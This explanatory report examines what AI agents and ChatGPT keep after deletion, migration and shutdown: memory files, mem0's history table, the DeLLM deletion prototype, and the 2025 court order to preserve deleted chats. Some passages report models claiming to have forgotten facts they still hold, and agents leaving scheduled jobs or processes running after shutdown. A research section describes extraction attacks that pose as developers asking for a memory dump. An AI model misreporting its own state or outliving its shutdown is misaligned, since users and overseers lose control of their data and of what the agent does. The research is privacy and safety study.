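# What AI agents retain after deletion, migration and shutdown

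## What an agent stores and what "deleted" can mean

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, stored memory and a program that carries out its actions. It can read a mailbox, search the web or fill in a form, and it can keep working for weeks. To do so, it has to store information such as notes about its user, summaries of old conversations, search indexes, logs, passwords and schedules. Leftover state is whatever part of this remains after the record, session or agent it belonged to should be gone. It may be data, such as a sentence in a backup, or activity, such as a program that still runs every morning.

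Data from deleted files has always lingered on disks, which engineers call data remanence. AI agents add two complications. They write much of the stored text themselves, so paraphrases of a message can remain after it is deleted, and what they store affects what they do next. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on such systems, uses this second point to define an agent as "always on" if its present behaviour depends on state from earlier interactions, even if it runs only once a day.

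### How an agent works

The language model keeps nothing from one call to the next. It takes in a stretch of text, the context window, and produces more text. The surrounding program does everything else. OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant that people run on their own machines and instruct through apps such as Telegram. It is a good example because investigators have examined its internals. Gruber and Hilgert (2026), in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems from the Forensic Analysis of OpenClaw*, installed it on a virtual machine, saved a disk image after each action, and compared successive images to see which files had changed.

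When a message arrives, the program adds it to a transcript. It then assembles the context from standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, recent conversation and memory files. According to *Agents of Chaos* (2026), OpenClaw inserts its notes about the user on every turn and, in private sessions, its long-term memory file too. As the model reads this text, it computes intermediate results for each piece, and the company that hosts the model may keep those results in a KV cache so that the next call can reuse them. The model then produces either an answer or a tool call. For a tool call, the program carries it out, adds the result to the context and the transcript, and calls the model again.

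Memory grows as this loop runs. When a conversation becomes too long for the context window, the program replaces the older part with a summary. Separate memory software may also extract facts. *Forget the Lineage* (Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane, 2026) describes the usual procedure. The software searches for related memories, shows them to a model together with the new messages, and has the model write new facts or summaries. It then turns each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and files it in an index. Later searches add these items to new prompts, where the model uses them to write further memories. Anything the system makes from source records, which are messages, documents and tool results, is derived memory. In one of the paper's runs, a model wrote 967 derived memories from 2,795 turns of conversation.

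Users seldom ask agents to store this information. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, 2026) examined 2,050 memory entries from 80 ChatGPT users and found that the system had created 96% of them without being asked. About 28% contained personal data as European law defines it.

### Mara's clinic

Suppose Mara runs an agent like OpenClaw on a rented server, with a hosted model, and her hosting company copies the disk every night. She tells the agent that she attends a cardiology clinic on Tuesdays and asks it to check the clinic's portal every morning. The table lists what those two sentences can leave behind. File locations are inside OpenClaw's folder unless they begin with a slash. The location of the credentials comes from *ASTELD* (2026), a classification of agents with OpenClaw as its case study, and the other locations follow Gruber and Hilgert's inventory.

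| Item | What it holds in Mara's case | Where it sits |
|---|---|---|
| Message | Her two sentences as typed | The messaging app; the session transcript |
| Context window | The message, instructions, memory files and recent turns | Working memory of the running program, with a copy to the model's host at each call |
| Transcript | The conversation, each tool call and the portal pages it returned | `agents/main/sessions/` |
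| Summary | "Talked about cardiology visits, set up portal check" | The transcript, or the day's file in `workspace/memory/` |
| Extracted fact | "Attends cardiology clinic on Tuesdays" | `MEMORY.md` or `USER.md` in `workspace/` |
| Embedding | Numbers for that passage, next to the passage itself | `memory/main.sqlite` |
| KV cache | The model's intermediate results for the context | Machines of the model's host |
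| Log | Times, tool calls, outcomes of each morning's check | `/tmp/openclaw/` and `cron/runs/` |
| Scheduled job | "Every day at seven, check the portal" | `cron/jobs.json` |
| Background process | The always-on gateway, and any helper agent it has started | Working memory; a register in `subagents/runs.json` |
| Access credential | The login for the portal | `openclaw.json` or an environment file, in plain text |
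| Backup | Earlier versions of the settings, and of everything else on the disk | `openclaw.json.bak` files; the hosting company's nightly copy |

Mara's request alone isn't enough to predict this list, because the model can carry out the same request in different ways. Gruber and Hilgert found that the same request for a reminder sometimes produced a scheduled job and sometimes an edit to `HEARTBEAT.md`, a checklist that the agent works through at intervals. Folder layouts and credential files stayed the same across their runs, so an investigator knows where to look, even without knowing what will be there.

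Now Mara tells the agent to forget that she goes to the clinic. It may well answer that it has. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Ohrimenko, 2026) found that current models fail to delete such information even when they claim to have forgotten it. Whatever the model answers, the files stay as they were unless the program gives it a way to delete. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (2026), a benchmark of forget requests, reports that the request changed nothing in most memory systems. In the simplest design, which embeds every turn and looks up similar ones later, the software embedded the request too, so Mara's store would gain another sentence about cardiology. LangMem, a memory system that does delete, made the opposite error and removed facts that no request had mentioned, including a user's street address.

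### Four meanings of "deleted"

Even a successful deletion can mean several things. The record may be hidden from Mara. It may be gone from the live store, meaning the files and databases the agent reads during normal operation. It may be unrecoverable by someone who has the disks. Or the record may no longer affect what the agent does.

If Mara deletes the conversation, OpenClaw takes the session out of its index and renames the transcript, adding ".deleted" and the time. The conversation disappears from her list, but the sentence about cardiology stays in the same folder, where anyone with a text editor can read it. This is called soft deletion. Large companies also separate hiding data from erasing it. Google first removes deleted account activity from view and only then begins to delete it from storage. Google Cloud explained in 2018 that its service may leave a grace period between the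 two steps so that customers can recover what they deleted by mistake.

Suppose Mara also removes the transcript, the memory notes and the database row. This clears the live store, but the data can remain on disk. Ameur and colleagues point out that deleted rows can stay in the database's free pages, soft-deleted vectors stay in index files, and backups keep everything. Last night's backup of Mara's server still has the whole conversation. At Google, deletion from working systems generally takes around two months, and encrypted backups can hold the data for up to six months.

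Ameur and colleagues set a strict standard for the third meaning. An attacker who later obtains everything ever written to storage, along with the system's current keys, should learn nothing about the forgotten input or any memory derived from it. Even if Mara's agent meets that standard, it can still act on what she said, because the standard doesn't cover the contents of working memory at the moment of forgetting. If the program is still running with her message in its context, it can keep Tuesday free when a colleague asks for a meeting. *Forgetting Without Restarting* (2026) tested a simpler version of this by deleting the stored record during a running session. The fact survived in the agent's answer, summary, plan and cache, just as it did when nothing was deleted.

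A memory can lose all influence and still be legible, so the four are not cumulative. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) uses "forgetting" only for this kind of change, in which a memory becomes less likely to come up while some form of it stays in storage. One system it reviews, Kumiho, keeps every old revision for auditing but leaves superseded ones out of normal searches. The agent might never mention Mara's clinic again, but a thief with a copy of the disk could still read about it.

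### Requests, migrations and shutdowns

An agent's state should be removed when someone requests deletion, when the agent migrates to a new machine or product, and when someone shuts it down for good.

Migration complicates deletion because it is meant to lose nothing. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed architecture for running many agents, requires a move to preserve context, delegated permissions, checkpoints and the continuity of records. If Mara's agent is moved this way, whatever her deletion missed moves with it, and a second set of files stays on the old server until somebody wipes it.

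Shutdown is difficult for a different reason, which is that an agent's work can outlive the agent. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) notes, in its rules for stopping agents under test, that an agent may already have handed a task to another agent, scheduled an action or started a program that runs by itself. The rules therefore call for a check of running processes, pending tasks and remaining access. The proposal *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) adds that someone must cancel tool calls in progress, revoke tokens and close sessions. If Mara only stops the gateway, the morning checks cease, but the job stays in `cron/jobs.json`, ready to run when the gateway starts again. Stopping the gateway also does not revoke the login to the clinic's server.

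The effect of deletion varies by product. OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* explains that deleting a chat pauses the task attached to it, while deleting a task leaves the chat in place. If the user has shared the task by link, deleting the chat does not remove the link, which includes a snapshot of the task's title, instructions and schedule. If Mara had set up her portal check there and shared the link with her sister, deleting the chat would have paused the checks but left the instructions open to anyone with the link.

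Two kinds of harm can follow. One is disclosure, such as an employer, a burglar or an employee of the hosting company learning that Mara has a heart complaint. The other is action that is no longer authorised, such as an agent logging in to her medical portal every morning after she has told it to stop. These harms need different remedies, because an agent can still log in after a backup is destroyed, and the backup is still readable after the login is revoked. A credential stored in plain text creates both risks, since anyone who reads it can also use it.

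### Why the copies exist

Most of these copies serve a useful purpose. The KV cache, which holds numerical arrays rather than the words themselves, saves time and money. At OpenAI's prices for most of its recent models, processing the same opening text in ten requests costs 2.15 times as much as processing it once, compared with ten times as much without the cache. OpenAI guarantees that cached entries last at least 30 minutes, or 12 hours at a higher price, but neither figure is a deadline for deletion. Google Cloud keeps redundant copies of customers' data for speed and to survive failures, in several regions if the customer chooses that setting. Grace periods and backups protect people from their own mistakes.

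Security is another reason to keep records. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* calls for a final audit record that outlasts every agent. After a break-in, that record may be the only evidence of what the agent did. But Ding and colleagues point out that if nobody can alter a log, nobody can erase Mara's clinic from it. Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to erasure in defined circumstances, while other legal duties, such as preserving evidence for a lawsuit, can require a company to keep what a user wants deleted.

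### How little research deals with giving up state

Ding and colleagues measured how much attention researchers have paid to each operation by coding 435 works. A work could count under several operations.

| What the work deals with | Works out of 435 |
|---|---|
| Retrieving state | 269 |
| Writing state | 200 |
| Auditing how the agent used state | 88 |
| Forgetting | 66 |
| Rolling back decisions that rested on bad state | 27 |

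Only 72 of the 435 works deal with authority, meaning what permits a stored item to influence an action. That is the question behind Mara's unwanted logins. None of the works reports how often recovery from corrupted state succeeds or what resources it takes.

The paper describes its collection as a scoped map, not a census. It is unlikely to have missed much of the work on deletion, rollback and permissions, and may over-represent it, because most of the search rounds targeted those topics. A second coder, working blind on 236 of the works, agreed fairly well on the stages (0.82). The share of each year's works that touch on forgetting, auditing or rollback rose from 12% in 2023 to 46% in 2026, though the 2026 data are incomplete and lean heavily on preprints.

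Even the count of 66 overstates the amount of work on erasure, because the usual technique in this group is decay, which lowers a memory's weight over time so that it comes up less often. With decay, the agent would gradually stop mentioning Mara's Tuesdays, but the record would stay in its database, where the right query could still find it.

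## ChatGPT's deletion controls and the 2025 order to keep deleted chats

ChatGPT stores what a user tells it in several places, and the user has to clear each one separately. Suppose Mara had told ChatGPT, instead of her own agent, about her Tuesday visits to the cardiology clinic. Her sentence would be in the chat. ChatGPT might also have written a saved memory, a short note stored apart from the chat, or added the fact to a memory summary, a general description of her that it keeps up to date. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, she would need to remove the fact from all of these, and from archived chats, saved files and connected apps such as Gmail.

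### What each control removes

When a user deletes a ChatGPT chat, it disappears from their account immediately. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, the company then schedules the chat for permanent deletion within 30 days, and its support staff cannot restore it. OpenAI may keep the chat longer if it has already removed the identifying details and unlinked the chat from the account, or if it has security or legal obligations to keep it.

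| What Mara does | What goes | What stays | Time limit OpenAI gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes a chat | The chat | Saved memories made from it; files saved to her Library | 30 days, with the exceptions above |
| Deletes a saved memory | The note | The chat it came from | Logs of the note may last up to 30 days |
| Selects "Delete and turn off memory" | The remembered information shown in the summary | Past chats | None |
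| Turns off "Reference chat history" | Information remembered from past chats | The chats themselves; saved memories | 30 days |
| Uses a temporary chat and doesn't save it | The chat, which never enters her history or creates a memory | A copy kept for safety purposes | Up to 30 days |
| Closes her account | Her account and data | A limited set of data that the law requires or permits OpenAI to keep | 30 days for the rest |

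If Mara deletes only the chat, ChatGPT can still use the note in its memory. If she deletes only the note, her sentence remains in the chat, and ChatGPT can find it there again as long as it has permission to refer to her chat history. The option "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT less likely to bring the subject up but does not delete the stored information.

Turning memory off doesn't delete old chats either. If Mara turns it back on a year later, ChatGPT may write new memories from the chats still in her history. Even while memory is off, OpenAI may use limited context from earlier conversations for safety in rare, high-risk situations.

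A temporary chat creates no memories, but it can read existing ones, so it could mention Mara's clinic unless she selects the unpersonalised version before she starts. If she uses a custom version of ChatGPT that sends data to an outside company, that company's policy applies, and OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT* warns that the company may keep the data for longer than 30 days. If she saves the chat, it becomes an ordinary one, which ChatGPT can use for memory.

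Deleting a ChatGPT account can leave subscriptions and ad campaigns active, as well as leaving data behind. OpenAI's *Deleting your ChatGPT account* tells users to first cancel any subscription bought through Apple, because deleting the account doesn't cancel it. It also warns advertisers that active campaigns may keep running and incurring charges after the advertisers lose access to the account that manages them.

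### A disputed 30 days

In November 2026 the news site GCN reported that a memory summary can survive for 30 days after the user deletes the chat it came from. The article, *One tap deletes a chatbot conversation* (Rojas, 2026), cites OpenAI's memory page, but the page has no such rule. It does set two 30-day limits, but deleting a chat triggers neither. One applies to logs of saved memories that the user has deleted, and the other applies to information remembered from past chats after the user turns off "Reference chat history".

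The headline is too optimistic about saved memories. They have no expiry date, so Mara's note would stay until she deleted it. OpenAI gives no figure for the memory summary and warns only that updates can take time. Rojas is right on the main point that deleting a chat doesn't necessarily delete what ChatGPT learned from it.

The article opens with a story about an assistant that mentions a detail from a chat the user deleted months earlier. It names no user and describes no test, so the story is unconfirmed. Even if something like this happened, a saved memory that survived the deletion would explain it, so the incident wouldn't show that OpenAI had kept the chat.

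### Why deleting one message may not be enough

ChatGPT users can delete a whole chat but not a single message in it. In August 2026, Ohrimenko compared ChatGPT's deletion controls with those of two other assistants. Microsoft's Copilot also lets users delete whole chats, as well as individual saved memories. In the test, a user removed a fact from Copilot's saved memories and asked Copilot to forget it, but Copilot retrieved it from the chat history and mentioned it again.

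Google's Gemini lets users delete individual prompts. The tester told Gemini "I live in Paris", then asked whether there was a river nearby, whether they could swim there and which museums to visit. The tester then deleted every message that named Paris, but the replies about the Seine and the Louvre remained. When the tester asked for a job application paragraph that named a preferred city, Gemini wrote that it was Paris.

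Gemini had written those replies with the deleted sentence in its context, and they carried the fact forward. Ohrimenko's rule for deletion follows from this. If the model had message *m* in its context when it wrote a reply, that reply depends on *m*, and so does any later reply that had the first one in its context. Written as a formula, the set to delete is

Dep(*m*) = {*m*} ∪ Dep(*m′*) for every reply *m′* whose context included *m*.

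In one conversation of eight messages, message 1 gave the user's city. The model used message 1 to write replies 2, 4 and 8, but wrote reply 6 from message 5 alone. Deleting message 1 therefore means deleting 2, 4 and 8 too, while 3, 5, 6 and 7 can stay. Limiting the model to recent messages doesn't remove the problem. In another test, the model saw only the last five messages, so it could no longer see message 1 when it wrote reply 8, but it got the city from reply 4, which it could still see.

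In an ordinary chat, the model reads the preceding messages before each reply, so everything after a deleted message would depend on it and the rule would require deleting it all. Ohrimenko therefore built a prototype called DeLLM. For each reply, it searches the stored history for at most five messages close in meaning to the new question and gives the model only those. It also records which messages went into which reply. When a deletion request arrives, DeLLM finds the matching messages, follows the recorded links from them and deletes every reply it reaches.

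Ohrimenko tested it with two small OpenAI models and two sets of invented facts. In one set, 100 fictional people each shared ten facts and later asked the system to remove one. In the other, the user asked it to remove 40 facts about two fictional authors. The figures are the percentage of questions about the deleted facts that the system answered correctly, as judged by another model.

| System | Model | Personal facts, before and after deletion | Author facts, before and after deletion |
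|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history in context | gpt-4.1-nano | 100, then 96 | 75, then 70 |
| Whole history in context | gpt-5-nano | 100, then 98.5 | 89, then 95 |
| DeLLM | gpt-4.1-nano | 100, then 2.5 | 95, then 27.5 |
| DeLLM | gpt-5-nano | 100, then 2.5 | 92.5, then 37.5 |
| No memory at all | gpt-4.1-nano | 1 | 32.5 |
| No memory at all | gpt-5-nano | 1.7 | 35 |

The last two rows show how well the models do by guessing, and DeLLM came close to that level after deletion. When gpt-5-nano had the whole history in context, it recalled the author facts better after the user asked it to remove them. Ohrimenko suggests that the request caused this, because it repeated each fact closer to the question.

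A simpler method is to delete every message that resembles the one the user wants removed. On 20 of the fictional people, this cut correct answers about the deleted fact to 9%, but correct answers about their other facts fell from 100% to 86%. To remove the deleted fact as well as DeLLM did, the method had to delete so many messages that only 25.8% of answers about the other facts were correct, whereas DeLLM caused almost no loss on those facts.

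DeLLM's main drawback is that the model sees less context. On 100 conversations written by people, it answered 79% of questions correctly with gpt-4.1-nano, compared with 84% when the model had the full conversation. With gpt-5-nano the figures were 69% and 76%. On the longer author profiles, DeLLM did better than the model with the full history, probably because there was less irrelevant text to read. Deleting a message also removes every reply that drew on it, including replies the user might want, and the accuracy scores don't count that loss.

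The prototype doesn't track links between a user's own messages, so if Mara had also written that her cardiologist wants her to walk more, that sentence could survive the deletion of the one about the clinic. The tests specified exactly which message to remove, whereas a real request may be vague. Ohrimenko's definition also includes soft deletion, which keeps the fact from the model but not from someone with access to the disks.

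### The order to keep deleted chats

For part of 2025, many ChatGPT users could not get their chats erased even if they followed all of OpenAI's instructions for deleting them. The New York Times had sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for using its articles to build their AI systems, and other news organisations later joined. The plaintiffs wanted ChatGPT's logs as evidence that it reproduced their work. In January 2025 they complained to Ona Wang, the magistrate judge in charge of disputes over evidence, that OpenAI was deleting some of them.

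Wang refused at first to make OpenAI keep everything and asked instead whether it could set aside the chats that users had asked to delete, or anonymise them. By May she still had no clear answer, and the news organisations had given her reason to think that the number of deleted chats was significant. Wang's *Order* (2025) of 13 May directed OpenAI to "preserve and segregate" all output logs that it would otherwise delete from then on, even if a user had requested the deletion or a privacy law might require it.

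According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, and businesses that used OpenAI's models through its programming interface (API). ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Edu were exempt. API customers with a zero-data-retention agreement were also exempt, because OpenAI never stored their prompts or answers. For everyone else, a deleted chat still disappeared from the screen, but OpenAI kept it in a separate store that only a small legal and security team could open.

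OpenAI's duty to set aside new chats ended on 26 September 2025, under terms that the parties had agreed and the court approved on 9 October in its *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). OpenAI must still keep the chats it had already set aside, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It must also keep new logs from accounts linked to nearly 90 web domains named by the news organisations, most of them news sites, wherever the accounts are.

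In October 2025 OpenAI described the remaining store as limited user data from April to September. The data starts in April, before the order, probably because chats that users deleted in the second half of that month were still in the 30-day period before permanent deletion when Wang ruled. The October agreement sets no date for destroying the store. OpenAI's running account of the case, *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, has entries up to October 2026 and doesn't mention the store's destruction.

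### Evidence against privacy

OpenAI argued that the deleted chats would add nothing to the tens of billions of conversations it already had, because it saw no reason to think they were any different. Wang's second *Order* (2025), which refused on 16 May to reconsider the first, questioned that assumption. In January, she had asked OpenAI about a hypothetical user who finds a way to get Times articles through ChatGPT without paying, hears about the lawsuit and deletes the evidence. If many people did this, a sample of the surviving chats would make infringement look rarer than it was.

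The error depends on how many chats people delete and how much those chats differ from the rest. If users delete one chat in ten, and getting around the paywall is five times as common in deleted chats as in the others, a sample of the surviving chats would understate the true rate by 29%. These numbers are hypothetical because OpenAI had told the court only that it had not kept a "fraction" of conversations. If deleted chats were just like the rest, there would be no error and OpenAI would be right.

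District Judge Sidney Stein, who hears objections to Wang's rulings, sided with her on 26 June. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he called it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they were using ChatGPT to infringe copyright. That inference doesn't establish how many users did so. Finding out required keeping deleted chats for a while and comparing them with surviving ones. Wang had invited both sides to suggest a test of this kind, or limits on what OpenAI had to keep. The agreement that ended the duty contains no report of such a comparison.

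In its objection of 3 June, OpenAI (2025) also argued that the order threatened the privacy of hundreds of millions of users and disregarded their choices, with no evidence to justify such a broad demand. It also cited the engineering work involved and its promises to customers. Bloomberg Law's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025) reported that Wang had already answered such complaints at a hearing on 27 May, saying that the data would not become public and that the order was "not forever". Her assurances dealt with publication but not with misuse of the stored data by an employee or an intruder, a risk that OpenAI's usual deletion would have removed.

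### The 20 million chats and the request for sanctions

The two sides then disputed which chats OpenAI had to hand over. OpenAI says the Times originally demanded 1.4 billion conversations in May 2025. They later agreed on a sample of 20 million from the tens of billions of logs that OpenAI held, but OpenAI wanted to search the sample and produce only the conversations that involved the news organisations' work. Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample, and Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026.

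According to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026), Wang reasoned that chats without any news content could also matter because they could bear on OpenAI's defence of fair use, the American rule that permits some copying without a licence. She thought users were protected well enough because the sample was a tiny part of the total, OpenAI would remove identifying details, and a court order restricted what the news organisations could do with the logs. OpenAI objected that these were private conversations of people with no part in the lawsuit. It says it has complied, and that its access controls are meant to stop the Times from copying or printing material that isn't directly relevant.

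In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that the logs date from before OpenAI installed a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected books and articles.

On 9 July 2026, the news organisations asked the court to punish OpenAI for hiding and destroying evidence. They allege that it deleted ChatGPT logs and for two years concealed tools that could search its training data and ChatGPT's answers for their articles. According to *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report on the accusation, an OpenAI engineer's testimony revealed that the company had already assembled about 78 million anonymised conversations before the lawsuit and used them to measure infringement. The news organisations also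 complain that OpenAI blacked out so much of the 20 million chats that they were unusable.

If the 78 million conversations exist as described, they weaken OpenAI's argument that preparing chats for the court was too burdensome and too risky for privacy. A copy of a chat in a collection like this could also remain after the user deletes the original, because OpenAI's 30-day deletion rule exempts chats it has already anonymised and separated from an account.

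OpenAI responded to the sanctions motion in August by saying that the news organisations were trying to "rewrite history" and avoid having to prove their case. According to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026), the company said it had spent hundreds of hours and millions of dollars on producing evidence. OpenAI's selective chronology of the lawsuit lists no ruling on the motion up to the end of October 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, reported on 2 November that the publishers were also still waiting for a summary judgment, which could decide the copyright claims without a trial.

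## Summaries and facts that memory software writes from a deleted message

ChatGPT's memory runs on OpenAI's servers, where outsiders cannot examine it. Developers who want similar memory for their own agents can install mem0, an open-source package that stores facts about users and looks them up later. Because its code is public, anyone can trace how it handles a message from arrival to deletion.

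### How mem0 turns one message into several records

An application passes new messages to mem0 through the `add()` function. *Mem0*, a review of the source code last updated on 30 May 2026, shows that the function follows the usual loop, in which a model reads the new messages alongside related memories and writes further memories, which mem0 embeds and stores. The software skips exact duplicates of existing memories, records each addition in a history table, saves the recent messages, and links the names of people, places and things to the new memories in a second index.

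Suppose Mara's agent used mem0. Her message about the clinic could become the memory "Attends cardiology clinic on Tuesdays". The agent's reply that it will check the portal every morning could become another, because mem0 has stored facts from the agent's messages as well as the user's since version 2.0.0. A week later, Mara might mention that she can't make lunch on Tuesday. The model would receive the first memory along with this new message, and could write "Unavailable for lunch on Tuesdays because of cardiology clinic", which names the clinic even though her message about lunch didn't.

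The duplicate check would keep all three because their wording differs. Customers of Mem0's hosted service can also have a model write a profile of each user from the stored memories, a feature Mem0 added to its client software in version 2.2.0. Mara's profile could then mention the clinic, even though the model would be working from stored memories rather than from what she typed.

Finding all these texts again is hard. According to *Mem0*, the package logs the changes to each memory but not the exact passage it came from. Someone who wants to delete everything derived from Mara's message therefore has to search by topic, and a search for "cardiology" could miss a memory that contains only "Keeps Tuesday mornings free". The safe alternative is to delete every memory the system has about her.

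### Why mem0 no longer deletes by itself

Until April 2026, Mem0 called the model twice. The first call extracted candidate facts, and the second compared them with existing memories to determine whether to add, update or delete a memory. Version 2.0.0 replaced both with a single call that can only add memories. If a user moves from New York to San Francisco, Mem0 now keeps both cities and relies on its search to put the current one first.

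The change stops the model from overwriting or deleting a good memory by mistake, and Mem0 reports that extraction takes about half as long. Together with a new search method, it raised mem0's score on LoCoMo, a test of recall over long conversations, from 71.4 to 91.6. But if Mara now types "forget about my clinic", `add()` cannot remove the memory. It can only store another one, perhaps recording that she asked. To delete the memory, the application, or a person using its controls, must call a separate function.

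### What the delete function keeps

That function, `delete()`, removes the memory from the vector index and records the deletion in the history table. Ameur and colleagues read the code of version 2.2.1 and found that this record includes the text of the deleted memory. Deleting "Attends cardiology clinic on Tuesdays" hides the sentence from searches but writes a new copy into the history table, which is in a SQLite database that also holds raw messages in plain text. In their trial, deletion cleared the planted secrets from mem0's live memories but left them on disk in both the history database and the vector index's own file.

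Mem0 doesn't seem to have changed this. On 28 November 2026 its release notes still listed 2.2.1 as the newest version, and none of the entries from 2.0.7 onwards mentions a change to what `delete()` writes. They do report repairs to other deletion functions:

- Before version 2.0.15, `delete_all()` fetched only one page of memories, about 100 in most databases, and silently left the rest.
- Before version 2.0.13, `reset()`, which empties the whole store, could leave old vectors on disk if another program had a file open.
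- Before version 2.0.8, `reset()` dropped the history table but left the saved messages.

Mem0 treated these as bugs, whereas Ameur and colleagues say the history table keeps deleted text by design. A history can be useful, for example to find out how a false memory got into the system. Ellipsis, another company with a memory product, warns developers in *DELETE /memories/{memory_id}* that deleted content stays in the history "for forensics".

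Mem0's *Remove Memories Safely* has no such warning. It presents deletion as a way to satisfy erasure requests under the GDPR and California's privacy law, and advises developers to confirm the deletion by searching again or by checking the dashboard or logs. A search reads the vector index, so it would find nothing even if the sentence were still in the history table. Mem0's *Making AI Memory Deletion Operational, Not Aspirational* (2026) recommends much the same test. It also cautions that conversation logs, backups and other systems need their own deletion procedures. But the history table is part of the memory package itself, so a developer could follow that advice and still miss the table.

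A developer who runs mem0 can also clear the person's entries from the history and message tables, but the text can remain in the vector index's file and in the free pages of the database that held those tables. These findings come from the open-source package and don't establish what Mem0's hosted service keeps. The hosted service also has a history, and Mem0 says each entry includes the conversation that led to the change.

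### Deleting the original but not the summary

In *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how often a secret survives in a summary after the system deletes the original message. They built their own memory system, which could store conversations as the user's original messages, as a list of key facts, or as one sentence per session. Before each answer, the system searched the stored text and gave the model the closest matches.

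The conversations came from LongMemEval, a collection of chat histories with questions that test long-term recall. The researchers planted three canaries, or unique invented secrets, in each history. Each canary read "my private session token is" followed by a code such as XQ7-VIOLET-3829. About 5.6 billion codes were possible, so a model that produced the right one had almost certainly got it from the memory system.

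They then tried to extract the codes in three ways: asking for the secret directly, asking what the agent remembered about the user, and posing as developers requesting a dump of its memory. The attacker could only talk to the agent and had no access to the files. The extraction rate (AER) is the share of canaries that appear word for word in the answers.

The Forgetting Residue Score (FRS) is the extraction rate after deletion, worked out separately for original messages and summaries:

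FRS*ₜ*(*S*, mode) = E[AER*ₜ*(*M′*, *c*)], where *M′* = forget(*M*, *c*, mode)

*M* is the memory before deletion, *M′* is the memory afterwards, *c* is the canary, *S* is the way the system stores conversations, *t* is either "original" or "summary", and E is the average over the test cases. The headline score is the worse of the two scores, FRS_worst = max*ₜ* FRS*ₜ*. If no codes can be recovered from the original messages but one in five can still be recovered from summaries, the headline score is 0.20, whereas the average of the two would be 0.10.

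The researchers compared five ways of handling a deletion request. The scores below are for Google's Gemma 3 12B model with key-fact summaries.

| Deletion mode | What it does to the original messages | What it does to the summaries | FRS_worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deletion, for comparison | Nothing | Nothing | 0.21 |
| Original only | Removes the code but keeps the old embedding | Nothing | 0.21 |
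| Original plus new summary | Removes the code and makes a new embedding | Rewrites them from the cleaned messages | 0 |
| Full purge | Removes the code, makes new embeddings and drops empty entries | The same | 0 |
| Tombstone | Replaces the code with the word "REDACTED" and makes a new embedding | The same | 0 |

Deleting only the original message was no better than deleting nothing. The score of 0.21 reflects how often the summariser had copied the code, and the deletion removed none of those copies. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini scored 0.22 under the same conditions. When the system stored only original messages, deleting them lowered Gemma's score from 0.79 to zero, because there were no summaries containing the code.

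The three zeros are less impressive than they look because the deletion procedure was given the exact code to remove everywhere, and the test then searched for that same code. Success was almost certain once the procedure reached the summaries. Mara's case is harder because "sees a heart specialist" reveals her secret without repeating any of her words. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their word-for-word check cannot detect paraphrases.

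The deletion test also used only 50 of the chat histories. None leaked, but even if all 50 were independent, the true leak rate could be as high as about 6%. The paper gives a confidence interval of zero to zero, but that interval comes from resampling the results, and resampling results with no leaks can never produce a leak.

### Summaries also leak less

Summaries made deletion harder, but they reduced the risk of extraction before deletion. In the main experiment, with 500 chat histories, replacing the original messages with key facts cut the extraction rate by about 60%, from 0.73 to 0.29 with Gemma and from 0.70 to 0.28 with GPT-4o-mini. The agents remained nearly as helpful; the share of questions about the user that they answered correctly fell by about five percentage points. Llama 3.1 8B, tested on 100 histories, showed a similar drop in extraction.

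Limiting the number of search results was a worse way to protect the codes. With original messages in the store, giving Gemma six results instead of one raised its share of correct answers from 0.46 to 0.66, but also raised the extraction rate from 0.47 to about 0.90. With summaries, the number of results barely affected extraction on these histories, because most summaries no longer contained the code.

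The 60% reduction probably wouldn't apply to Mara's clinic. A summariser drops a random code because it looks unimportant, but it is supposed to keep facts like her regular medical appointment. The paper's scores for individual facts in the agents' answers are consistent with this. Gemma's recall of exact strings fell from about 0.40 to 0.37 with key-fact summaries and to 0.32 with one-sentence summaries, while its recall of facts that could be paraphrased barely changed.

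### Asking an agent to forget in ordinary language

Chen and colleagues told their system exactly which text to delete. Mara is more likely to say "please forget about my hospital visits" and expect the agent to work out what to delete. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* presents BEMULA, a benchmark that tests agents on requests like this. It has 50 invented users whose conversations run from about 100 to 3,500 turns, with 135 requests to forget something and 1,742 test questions.

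| Type of request | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One fact | 32 | A medical check-up in December 2024 |
| Several facts | 23 | A plan to study nursing and a favourite cycling route |
| A whole category | 26 | Everything about the user's finances |
| An inference | 13 | How long the user has lived at their address, which they never stated |
| A period of time | 20 | Everything around June 2024 |
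| A replacement | 21 | Old restaurant preferences, now Italian only |

A system could appear to forget perfectly by never storing anything, so each conversation has a control version in which small talk replaces the request. The system processes both versions, and a language model grades its answers. A human checker agreed with the grader on 98 of 100 answers. The main measures are:

- **Retention:** the share of target facts that the system can state in the control version.
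- **Forgetting efficacy:** the share of questions about target facts for which the system says after the request that it doesn't have the information. For replacements, it has to give the new value.
- **Preservation:** the share of questions about unrelated facts that it still answers correctly after the request.
- **Relearning:** the share of new facts of the same kind that it can learn afterwards.
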